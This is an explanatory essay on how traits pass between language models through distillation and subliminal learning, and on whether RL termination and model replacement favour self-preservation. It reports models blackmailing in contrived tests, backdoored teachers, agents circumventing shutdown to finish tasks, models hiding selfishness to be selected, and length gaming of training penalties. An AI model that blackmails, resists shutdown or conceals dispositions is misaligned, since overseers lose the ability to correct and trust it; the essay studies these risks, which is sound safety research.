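Student models pick up more from their teachers than the skill a developer wants them to learn. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found that students reproduce their teacher's characteristic sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. In *Imprinting* (2026), students learned a task from versions of a Qwen model that were more inclined either to avoid harm or to accept it. The students' tendency to avoid or accept harm shifted towards their teacher's. The effect was weaker and less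 consistent with teachers from the Mistral family.

Distilled models inherit some traits poorly. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. These teachers almost always refused requests containing their trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, though students trained on the teachers' word probabilities could inherit substantially more. Broad habits survived both kinds of training better. So a disposition that appears only in rare circumstances, such as helping a related model that is about to be shut down, should pass on poorly unless it is part of a broader habit.

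### Subliminal learning

A student can also acquire a trait from text that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave this effect its name. Their basic experiment has four steps:

1. Give a model a trait, either by instructing it (for instance, to love owls) or by fine-tuning it. This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher produce unrelated material, such as lists of numbers.
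3. Discard anything that breaks a strict format or refers to the trait.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on what remains, and ask this student about its favourite animal.

According to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (2026), students of a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for students of a neutral teacher. Computer code and worked solutions to mathematics problems also carried traits. So did number lists from a misaligned teacher, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Another student gave violent answers to ordinary questions after training on a misaligned teacher's reasoning, although the researchers had kept only correct and harmless examples. Cloud and colleagues asked language models to find the hidden traits in the data, but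 the models could not do so reliably. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, later found the effect in paraphrases of ordinary sentences. A student's preference for an animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, sometimes even when the sentences expressed dislike of that animal.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how this can happen. It covers a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher and takes one sufficiently small step of gradient descent to imitate the teacher's output. The step moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the input was. In outline, let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the table of slopes that relates each output to each weight. Reducing this difference by gradient descent changes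 the student's weights by

student's change ≈ η JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. To see whether the student is following the teacher, multiply its change by the teacher's:

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|²

Because a squared length cannot be negative, the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves closer whenever the trait affects the output at all, even if the output is lists of numbers.

The argument requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights. If they don't, their outputs differ in many ways unrelated to the trait, and J describes a different network. The argument also covers only one small step, so it doesn't predict how strong a preference will become after thousands of them. But the experiments fitted it. Number lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, passed on its preference to students with the same base but not to students based on Qwen2.5.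 Two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, did pass traits to each other, probably because both came from the same checkpoint, so transfer seemed to work almost as a test of common ancestry.

### Is the effect an artefact?

Most of these experiments on openly available models used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning. It leaves a table of original weights W₀ alone and trains an addition to it:

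W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

B and A are narrow tables of width r, called the rank, and α sets the size of the addition. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the LoRA rank in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Before fine-tuning, a Qwen model named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9 percent of the time. After fine-tuning on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so 1.0 percent of the time at rank 2, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 10.3 percent at rank 512. In their experiments, the effect vanished when training could change every weight. It also depended on context. The students had trained with a standing instruction that began by telling them they were Qwen, and removing it for the test cut the rank-32 figure to 12.9 percent. Switching off the learned addition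 at the word "Qwen" alone removed most of the effect.

*Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank*, a July 2026 reply, showed that the pattern across ranks came mostly from using a single step size. With a step size suited to each rank, low ranks transferred the trait from 10,000 examples. Higher ranks and full fine-tuning needed more distinct examples, up to a million for full fine-tuning. Forty passes through the same 10,000 examples had less effect than two passes through 25,800. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) had also found the effect only under low-rank training, and only with optimisers that adjust the step size separately for each weight. But Tang, Anand and Paulo then produced it by full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026).

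So the effect isn't an artefact of low-rank training, but the critics were right that it is fragile. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), an independent reproduction, found very uneven results. Qwen students trained on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of answers, against 0.06 percent for controls. But Qwen students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals, and Mistral's Ministral model showed almost no effect.

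### How much ancestry matters

Tang and colleagues also tested whether teacher and student must share a starting point. They used Pythia, a family of small research models whose versions have different starting weights and were trained on the same text in different orders. They counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student, and measured how much those students' preference had risen.

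| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer without common ancestry is therefore possible, and it also occurred between Pythia and OLMo, a family with a different design. Among the Pythia models it was usually very weak. Other results don't follow the table's order, so the table shouldn't be read as a scale of kinship. Among OLMo models, identical pairs had a median rise of 9.6 points, but pairs that shared starting weights and had trained on different text did no better than pairs with different starting weights. When students learned from the teacher's word probabilities, identical pairs had no consistent advantage. In 13 of 30 pairings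 of different models, a teacher made from the other model had more influence than one made from the student's own base model.

Relatedness depends on shared heritable traits, not on family trees. A student model that copies a trait from a teacher in another model family can therefore count as the teacher's relative for that trait, even though the two share no weights.

### Imperfect inheritance

A student model often inherits a trait slightly different from its teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers a favourite colour, city or animal and measured how the student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers changed. Each student shared a base model with its teacher. In 75.3 percent of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. The answer that gained most was often closely related to the favourite.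 For example, a teacher whose favourite was emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than "emerald". In one run where the teacher's favourite was vermilion, the student's probability of answering "red" rose about 54,000-fold relative to a control student, while its probability of answering "vermilion" rose only 1.2-fold.

The last term of the Price equation, E(w Δz), accounts for this difference between parents and offspring. It is zero for exact copies but not for distilled models, so a trait can change down a line of descent without any selection. For example, a series of distillations that began with vermilion might well end with red.

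Traits can nevertheless last for many generations. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracked one through ten rounds of distillation using a probe, a simple detector that reads a network's internal activity. The signal dropped sharply in the first round, then declined slowly, and in the tenth generation was still about 58 percent as strong as in the original teacher. A trait could also remain in a model without showing in its behaviour when the test did not resemble the training.

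### Hereditary traits

The animal experiments use preferences that researchers planted. In June 2026 Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team studied traits that had arisen unintentionally in Gemini, Google's family of models. The team called them hereditary traits because they kept reappearing in new models even after developers filtered out training examples that displayed them. It examined distress after repeated criticism, disbelief that the year was 2026, and blackmail in a contrived test where a model discovers compromising information about someone.

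The team took an early version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not yet learned to act as an assistant and trained it on answers to 10,000 prompts from the developers of Olmo 3, varying only which model wrote the answers. The trained model doubted the date and blackmailed when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely did neither when trained on the original answers, which came from two Chinese models. Distress, however, depended little on which model wrote the answers.

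The team then changed the answers to only some prompts. Using Gemini's answers to 540 prompts where a model's answer involved role-play, and the original answers to the rest, was enough to produce blackmail. Using the original answers to those 540 and Gemini's answers to the rest prevented it. But deleting the 540 prompts had almost no effect. Google DeepMind suggests that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays a role, and that a student inherits the blackmail by inheriting this readiness. This would explain how a rare behaviour can survive distillation when a backdoor mostly does not.

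In a later replication with openly available models, the trait passed from one company's model to another's. The teacher was Google's Gemma 4, which blackmailed in almost every run of a similar test, and the student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super.

| Nemotron's training | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Before distillation | 5% |
| Gemma's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts | 26% |
| The same, without the 844 role-play prompts | 26% |
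| The same, with another teacher's answers to the role-play prompts | 9% |

The substitute teacher was a small Qwen model that blackmailed in 2 percent of runs. Deleting the prompts presumably leaves the student without guidance on role-play, so it falls back on what Gemma's other answers imply. The substitute's answers probably teach it something different. The result doesn't hold for every student, since a smaller Qwen model trained on Gemma's answers blackmailed in at most 1 percent of runs.

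At least for distress, a student doesn't have to believe it is Gemma to behave like Gemma. In the replication, distress also passed from a Gemma teacher to a Qwen student. Removing every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma, but left it just as distressed.

Google DeepMind took its results as evidence against subliminal learning because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights. That inference looks weaker now that Tang and colleagues have found transfer between models with different starting weights. Replacing about 5 percent of the answers prevented blackmail, which is a better reason to doubt subliminal learning. If the trait had passed through statistical traces unrelated to its content, the remaining 95 percent should have transmitted it too.

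### Inheritance without kin selection

Models clearly meet one of Lewontin's requirements, since they resemble the models they came from, sometimes in traits that nobody wanted to keep. Fine-tuning and distillation also supply variation. Kin selection, however, requires that the number of descendants a model leaves depend on how it treats its relatives, and this was not true in any of these experiments. The researchers chose which model would be the teacher, so a teacher's preference for owls did not give it more students, and Gemma's blackmail did not give it more descendants. Laufer and colleagues mention kin selection only as a theory that future work might apply to families of models.

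Developers choose a base or teacher model for reasons such as ability, cost and licence terms. If a popular teacher favoured related models, its students might inherit that tendency along with its skills. Favouritism could then become common without ever having helped a model to spread.

Kin selection cannot act among deployed copies of one model, even though they are as closely related as possible, because they have no heritable differences. Their behaviour can vary with their instructions, but a restarted copy does not inherit those instructions. Suppose that half the copies help other copies because their instructions happen to invite it, and that the company restarts these helpful copies three times as often as the rest. The covariance in the Price equation is then 0.25. But a restarted copy has the same weights as every other copy and gets new instructions, so its probability of helping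 is still one-half. The equation's last term is therefore −0.25, and the total change in the proportion of helpful copies is zero.

Selection could still act between different models, much as it acts between bodies whose cells are all clones. A developer might test two candidates by running each as a team of copies, then build the next version from the candidate whose team does better. A candidate whose copies finish one another's work would have an advantage, so helpfulness towards copies could spread. The copies would not need to recognise their relatives, because all their teammates would be relatives. Limited dispersal has a similar effect in animals, since those that stay near their birthplace tend to live among kin. But the test would not favour helping copies in preference to other models, because each team contains only copies of one model.

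## Is the end of an episode a kind of death?

In reinforcement learning, an agent may fall off a cliff in a simulated world, which ends the episode and any further reward. Programmers call this termination, and they often say that the agent has died. Agents trained in such worlds usually learn to stay away from cliffs, much as animals do. But an agent can also learn to hurry towards the end of the episode, depending on how the designer set the rewards.

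### What ending is worth

The value of any point in an episode is the total discounted reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, that the agent can expect from then on. Mathematically, an episode that terminates enters an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where every reward is zero. Termination therefore has a value of 0, apart from any reward for the last step.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent receives +1 at every step. Continuing forever is worth

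1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

If the reward is +1 at every step, continuing is worth 10 and ending is worth 0, so the agent learns to avoid ending the episode. If the designer subtracts 2 from every reward, so that each step gives −1, continuing is worth −10 and ending is still worth 0, so the agent learns to end the episode as soon as it can.

In a task that never ends, the subtraction would lower the value of every course of action by 20 and leave their order unchanged. This is why *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) can treat a constant shift as leaving the best policy unchanged. The shift matters when the agent's actions affect how long the episode lasts. Sometimes nobody has chosen the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) discusses programs that infer a reward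 from people's choices between examples of behaviour. In the case it analyses, the inferred reward fits the choices equally well whatever constant the program adds, so the choices don't determine whether ending the episode is desirable. One remedy is to include the zero-reward steps after termination in the training.

Designers often choose the sign of the per-step reward on purpose. They may reward a simulated walker for every time step it stays upright, and penalize an agent in a maze for every step so that it hurries to the exit. A reward for the last step can also change whether an agent does better by continuing or by ending the episode. If reaching the exit gives a reward of 12, even the agent that receives +1 per step should leave at once.

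The sum resembles Hamilton's formula for the strength of selection on survival, which adds up an animal's future offspring. But an animal cannot have a negative number of offspring. When it has few or none still to come, as in old age, its survival can become unimportant to selection, but not harmful. Survival can be harmful only through its effects on relatives, as in Hamilton's camouflaged moths.

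### An idealised agent that can die

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a related result about AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI can learn any environment that a computer could simulate, although no computer could run AIXI itself. It predicts what it will perceive next with probabilities that may add up to less than 1. For example, it might expect light with probability 0.6 and darkness with 0.3. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability of death, meaning that AIXI will never perceive anything again.

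They first showed that such an agent behaves as if death were an absorbing state with zero reward, even though nobody programmed the zero. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1, and the best when they range from −1 to 0. Two theorems cover a version of the agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent won't take an action that leads to certain immediate death, provided that some other action is worth more than zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available.

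When death is only a risk, the agent weighs it against the reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which a safe action yields a reward of 1 and a perilous one yields 2 but has a one-half chance of causing death. If successive rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If the perilous action yielded 4, always taking the risk would be worth 4/3, and the agent would take it.

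The possibility of death also distorts what AIXI learns. AIXI can never observe its own death, so each danger it survives lowers its estimate of the chance of dying on its actual course, and that estimate tends towards zero. It may still assign a high probability of death to actions it has always avoided, such as jumping off a cliff.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent trained with them would destroy itself once it could, instead of making itself ever more intelligent. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that this agent would be fairly safe but not very useful, because it would shut down instead of working.

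Wyeth and Hutter also question whether the missing probability means death. It arises because some of the agent's hypotheses stop making predictions, and they know of no strong argument that this tends to coincide with a chance of dying. They propose treating it as ignorance, and they study a cautious agent that assumes the worst about whatever its hypotheses leave open. If the lowest possible reward is zero, the worst that can follow is zero reward forever, so this agent values its options exactly as before. If rewards are negative, the worst is endless penalties, so the agent no longer sees the missing probability as an escape. Self-destructive behavior therefore depends on treating the missing probability as an end worth zero, as well as on the sign of the rewards.

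### Terminal states and time limits

Many episodes end because the training program stops them after a fixed number of steps, regardless of what the agent did. The program then starts a new episode somewhere else, which gives the agent more varied experience. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes these time limits from true terminal states such as a fall.

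The distinction matters because of bootstrapping, a shortcut that many training programs use. Instead of waiting for all the future rewards, the program estimates the value of a position from the next reward and its current estimate for the next position:

target = r + γ × (estimated value of the next position)

At a true end there is no next position, so the target is r. In the example with +1 per step, a step that continues the episode has a target of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and a step into a terminal state has a target of 1. If the program records a time limit as a termination, it trains the agent to value a good position at 1. An agent that cannot observe how much time is left gets a target of 10 on some visits to that position and 1 on others, and learns a misleading average.

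When a time limit is part of the task, as in a timed game, the agent should see how much time remains. When the limit is only a convenience for training, the program should estimate future rewards as if the episode had continued. Pardo and colleagues tried both approaches on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying alive. An episode ends early if the robot falls.

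| How training handled the time limit | What the robot learned |
|---|---|
| As a real end, with the remaining time visible | To leap forward and fall just before the limit, in a "photo finish" |
| As a real end, with the time hidden and no discounting | To stay in place and collect the bonus |
| As an interruption, with the future still counting | To hop for at least a million steps, after training on episodes of 200 |

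The robot and its rewards were the same each time, so none of these responses to falling is inherent to the robot. It stopped avoiding falls when falling no longer had a downside. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that treating time limits as interruptions also improved other simulated walkers, especially those that often lasted the full 1,000 steps.

### What survives an episode

Hopper can fall thousands of times in training, and its weights carry over after each fall, adjusted for what happened. A fall is therefore more like a painful lesson than a death. Neither an animal nor AIXI learns anything from its own death, and death changes a species only by removing some of its members.

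Under gradient descent, a short episode doesn't remove a network, but in population-based training it may lead to removal, depending on the rewards. If the task rewards every step, workers whose episodes end early will tend to score badly, and selection will favour those that keep their episodes going, whereas a task that penalises every step will favour those that finish quickly.

Perhaps what dies is the run, meaning one particular course of events and whatever the agent remembers of it. Runs compete, as behaviours within a policy do, but their success depends on reward rather than length. A run may earn its whole reward by ending, while an animal has to stay alive to have more offspring of its own. In the standard setting, an agent also stops receiving reward when its episode ends, so it gains nothing from what happens to others afterwards, though some experiments with relatives change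 this rule.

### Whether the habit carries over

Agents learn to avoid termination when their actions affect it and continuing usually brings more reward. They can also learn to avoid it when the rewards don't favour continuing. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) studied agents that learn only from a fixed set of recordings, without trying actions themselves. They replaced the true rewards in recordings of Hopper with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards with their signs reversed. Agents trained on these wrong rewards often still performed much better than the policy that had produced the recordings, and they stayed upright for longer. Several algorithms gave similar results on dozens of sets of recordings.

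This happens partly because offline algorithms are pessimistic. They assign low value to unfamiliar situations, so the agent sticks to situations the recordings cover. The recordings also tend to be biased towards success, because people often stop recording when something goes wrong. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that contains a key and some lava. Recordings stopped early if the agent touched lava, and the longest were those where it reached the key and stayed there. The algorithm gave short recordings the lowest value, so the agent went for the key whatever the rewards were.

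The recordings over-represent survivors, as a living population does, but no network died to produce the effect. "Survival instinct" is also a misleading name, because these agents preserve their familiarity with their surroundings. Li and colleagues warn that if the recordings are biased against the behaviour the user wants, even the right rewards will not produce it.

Habits of this kind can extend well beyond the training conditions. Hopper's million steps are 5,000 times the length of its training episodes, although the task and the danger stayed the same. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argue for a more ambitious claim, that trained agents will tend to avoid shutdown in situations they have never met. Training does not settle how an agent values situations it never encountered, so many sets of values are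 consistent with its behaviour in training. Suppose that in a new situation the agent can shut down for a single reward of 5, or go to a place that it can revisit at every step for a reward of 0.3. With γ at 0.9, revisiting is worth 3, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 0.3 and revisiting is worth 50, so it carries on. If both sets of values are equally likely to come out of training, the agent shuts down at most half the time, and less often if there are more such places to revisit.

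The calculation works only if rewards are positive, because repeated visits lower the total when each visit has a negative reward. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) disputes the assumption that all the values consistent with training are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if no albino snake appeared in its training. Thorstad argues that a model may likewise infer from similar cases that it should honour a shutdown request.

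Thorstad is right that training shapes behaviour in new situations, but this applies to bad habits as well as good ones. If an agent has earned reward by putting off the end of its episodes, it may well put off similar endings elsewhere. This makes it more important to know what training has rewarded.

### Training agents to be neutral about length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to prefer the better of two runs of the same length but to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It would then have no reason to give anything up for a longer run, so people could shut it down.

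Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first tried this on simple agents that collect coins in a grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to larger networks and language models. In one of their grids, the run ends after two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds a third. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a two-step run and a coin worth 4 in a three-step run. An agent that simply collects as much value as it can will press the button every time.

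The new method runs the agent through the same grid 32 times. It scales the rewards so that the best short run and the best long run give the same reward, then reduces the reward for whichever length the agent has chosen more than half the time. Suppose each excess choice multiplies the reward by 0.9. If the agent chose the long run on its first two attempts, a third long run would earn 0.9 times the usual reward and a short one would earn 1/0.9, or about 1.11 times. The agent does best by choosing each length half the time and taking the best coin available on it.

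A fuller version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two language models with eight billion weights each. After training, the models answered new questions about choosing between runs. They also answered an unfamiliar kind of question, in which they could make an early shutdown less likely by accepting a lower score for each possible length of run.

| Model | Probability of choosing the longer run | Probability of influencing shutdown |
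|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 99.5% | 62% |
| Qwen, after training | 48.7% | 30% |
| Llama, before training | 78.9% | 42% |
| Llama, after training | 50.2% | 23% |

Influencing shutdown also raised the expected score, so the high figures before training are not evidence that the models valued their own existence. The change took one pass through 2,048 questions, so a preference about run length seems easy to alter, at least in multiple-choice questions about imaginary shutdowns, which are still very different from an agent facing a real one. The Llama model also became reluctant to influence shutdown even where doing so would have improved its score for every length of run, which is slightly different from neutrality.

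Thorstad objects that neutrality can mean giving up large rewards, since a neutral agent would still choose the short run half the time even if the long one offered a thousand times as many coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness only compares runs of the same length, and they have not yet tested how well neutral agents do overall. According to a reply published with the fuller version, although neutrality alone doesn't stop an agent from creating other agents, exact copies would be neutral too, and copies with different preferences would be much harder to make.

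### Episodes in language models

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how these ideas apply to language models. An episode is usually one response, which starts with the first token (a word or part of a word) and stops when the model produces a special end marker or reaches a maximum length. The reward is typically zero until the end, when a program scores the answer, so generating more tokens brings no reward in itself. Because γ is usually 1, a right answer earns as much after 10,000 tokens as after 100. The model normally ends the episode itself by choosing the end marker.

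Adding a constant to every final score should change nothing here, because each response receives exactly one score. But the training algorithm can make the sign matter again. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, analysed Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that averages its error measure, the loss, over all the tokens in a response. For a final reward R and a response of T tokens, the average loss is roughly proportional to

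−R / (T(1 − λ))

where λ is a setting that controls how far back from the end the reward has an effect, often 0.95. With a final reward of −0.5, this comes to 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. Wrong answers thus cost less when they are long, and by the same formula right answers do better when they are short. Fatemi and colleagues trained a small model on four problems that it always got wrong, and its loss fell as its responses grew longer. An observer might take the growing responses for reluctance to stop, but length merely diluted the penalty.

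Developers also adjust length on purpose. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) set γ below 1 and got shorter responses with the same average accuracy. At γ = 0.9999, for instance, the reward for a right answer is 0.90 after 1,000 tokens and 0.37 after 10,000. The method in *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) rewards long responses early in training and penalises them later. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses shrank almost to nothing under one set of rewards and grew uncontrollably under another.

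The confusion between time limits and real ends has also returned in language model training. Training programs cut off responses that reach the maximum length, and many penalise them by default. *DAPO* (2025) showed that this can penalise sound reasoning merely for being long, and tried leaving the cut-off responses out of training. Leaving them out helps when the limit is short, but *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that penalising them worked better at a limit of about 32,000 tokens. In *VL Norm* (2025), leaving them out produced the longest responses of all the methods compared, probably because excessive length was no longer penalised.

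*EasyPPO* (2026) reports an extreme case. When training excluded unfinished responses, the share of responses that reached the limit rose towards 100 percent. Because training maximised the reward among completed responses only, a model that completed one response in a hundred and got it right would have had a perfect score. The model almost never ended an episode by itself, although it was never rewarded for continuing.

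When a language model works as an agent, one episode can be a whole task with many actions, such as repairing a program. The reward usually depends on completing the task, so a model that was shut down early would lose the reward. If a model in training could block the shutdown and then finish, reinforcement learning would strengthen the blocking along with the other steps that led to success. In tests, some models have circumvented shutdown to finish a task. But a habit learned this way is a means of completing the task. Continuing after the task is done earns no more reward, and the same training teaches the model to stop then.

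## Does replacing model versions select for self-preservation?

If a model learned to block a shutdown so that it could finish its task, replacing the model would also remove that habit. Whether later models had it too would depend on how developers choose and build new versions. They typically train several candidates, release those that do best in tests, and retire older models to free computers for newer ones. They also train successors on an old model's outputs and learn from what went wrong with it.

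Developers replace models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and will withdraw it from its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models, on 11 December 2026. GPT-5.1 lasted only four months in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that developers usually train each new large model from scratch, so traits pass from one model to the next mostly through text and the developers' methods.

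This process would select for self-preservation only if versions differed in how strongly they guard their own existence, those that guard it more contributed more to later models as a result, and the later models kept the trait through their own training. Staying in service longer is not enough by itself, just as an animal that lives long without breeding does not pass on its traits. Longer service might increase a model's influence on its successors indirectly, by giving developers more conversations to learn from.

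### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that selection of this kind is likely and dangerous. His first premise is that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. They vary, because many companies adapt them to many uses. New systems resemble old ones even when developers train them from scratch, because developers reuse designs, data and training environments. And customers adopt some systems more widely than others.

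A second premise, from Hendrycks, is that people will more often remove an AI that is simple to switch off than one so entangled in daily operations that switching it off would be very inconvenient. An AI could also make its removal less likely by persuading its operators that an off-switch makes it unreliable, pleading with them, or being so charming that its users would be outraged to lose it. None of this requires a wish to survive. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whatever the intent. His biological example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will swallow them both.

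Hendrycks thinks selection might instead favour altruism in AIs, but only towards other AIs, because kin selection and reciprocity depend on similarity and mutual benefit. He states Hamilton's rule backwards, writing that the ratio of cost to benefit must be greater than relatedness, when it must be smaller. His conclusion still holds under the correct rule, because if people and AI systems have a relatedness of about zero, no benefit to people is large enough to outweigh a real cost to an AI.

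Hendrycks's last premise is that developers cannot simply select the AIs they would like, because a company that insists on unselfish systems may lose to one that does not. He cites chess, where developers moved from programs with readable rules to neural networks that nobody fully understands because the networks performed better. Under such pressure, people select whatever keeps them competitive, so he thinks the line between artificial and natural selection hardly matters. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

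The argument is strongest when it assumes only that people remove some systems less readily than others and build new systems on the ones that remain. This requires no scheming or change of goals. But even if every premise is true, it does not follow that models will resist replacement. Hendrycks himself notes that a selfish agent in his sense might give up power, or sacrifice itself, for agents that resemble it. A model that accepted replacement by a successor trained on its outputs could spread its traits further than one that resisted.

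### AI as a domesticated species

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that this tells us much about the result. Dogs meet those conditions too, since they vary, inherit their temperaments, and differ in how many puppies they leave. But people decide which dogs breed, and they often kill aggressive ones or keep them from breeding, so many breeds have become meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses a broad sense, which covers dog breeding, to show that AI systems will evolve, and then predicts the outcome from a narrow sense, in which nobody chooses what reproduces.

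Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI models fit this description well. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making altered copies of itself and competing with rival models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich also use Godfrey-Smith's framework, which treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In textbook cases of Darwinian evolution, offspring inherit from a few parents, and change comes in small, undirected steps. AI companies borrow from one another and sometimes redesign a system completely, with some idea of what the changes will do. They may also weed out models that show signs of selfishness. None of this guarantees safety, since people have bred dogs to fight and could build AI systems to kill.

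Much of the dispute is therefore about how free the breeders are. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition favours whatever customers and regulators reward. They cite aviation, where airlines compete hard but flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts all punish accidents. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, for example, exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They make a similar case for nuclear power.

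I think this answers the claim that competition always favours selfishness, but it doesn't settle whether the breeders can see the traits they need to select against. A plane crash is public, but a disposition to resist shutdown may not show until someone attempts a shutdown that matters. Boudry and Friederich grant that neural networks are unusually opaque, and reply that breeders worked for millennia without understanding inheritance. They mention that some new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. This example supports both sides, because ignorance let a dangerous trait through but did not lead breeders to select for it.

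Similarly, a trait that developers cannot see may drift up or down, and will spread only if it has some other advantage. Self-preservation could have one, because a model that persistently works around obstacles may complete more long tasks, and may treat shutdown as an obstacle too. Selection for completing tasks would then favour avoiding shutdown as a side effect, even though every developer would have preferred a docile model.

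Hendrycks also worries that a model could work out how people select models and hide its selfishness in order to be selected. Boudry and Friederich answer that this argument is nearly circular, because the model must already be selfish to have anything to hide. They are right that selection cannot explain the first such model, but selection always starts from variation it did not produce, and a language model could learn a slight tendency toward self-preservation from human writing. Their better reply is that, for selection to strengthen this tendency, slightly more selfish models would have to win generation after generation without developers noticing and responding.

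### How strong is the pressure?

Information theory gives a rough upper limit. Choosing one candidate out of eight conveys at most

log₂ 8 = 3 bits

because it takes three yes-or-no answers to single out one of eight. If a developer did this for 20 generations, the choices would convey at most 60 bits, slightly less than a computer uses to store an eight-letter word. Those bits also have to cover everything the developer cares about, including coding ability, speed and cost. Little would be left for the model's attitude to its own survival.

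Developers may have fewer than eight full-size candidates to choose from. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* explains that the best known way to use a computing budget is to train one big model, after tuning the process on small ones, rather than to divide the budget among millions of tiny runs. Developers have more choice among checkpoints and fine-tuned variants. But the information a choice can convey grows slowly with the number of options, and choosing one variant out of a thousand conveys only about 10 bits.

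Gradient training receives far more information than selection among model versions. If a model gives the next word in a text a probability of one-eighth, that word conveys 3 bits, as much as choosing one version in eight, and training texts contain trillions of words. In reinforcement learning, 2,048 answers marked right or wrong can convey up to 2,048 bits, as much as 683 generations of choosing one version in eight. Cullen and colleagues made their language models almost neutral between longer and shorter runs with one pass through 2,048 questions.

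The number of bits does not say how far a particular trait moves. Breeders estimate that from the correlation between the trait and whatever they select for. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of eight candidates is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so

change per generation ≈ 1.42 × ρ × h

in standard deviations of the trait, where ρ is the correlation between the trait and the score, and h is the fraction of the difference that successors inherit. Suppose self-preservation has a correlation of 0.1 with the score and successors inherit half the difference. It then rises by 0.07 standard deviations per generation, or 0.7 in ten generations if the candidates keep varying as much as before. That would be noticeable in a breed of dog. Candidates from one developer probably differ much less than dogs do, though, because they share most of their training.

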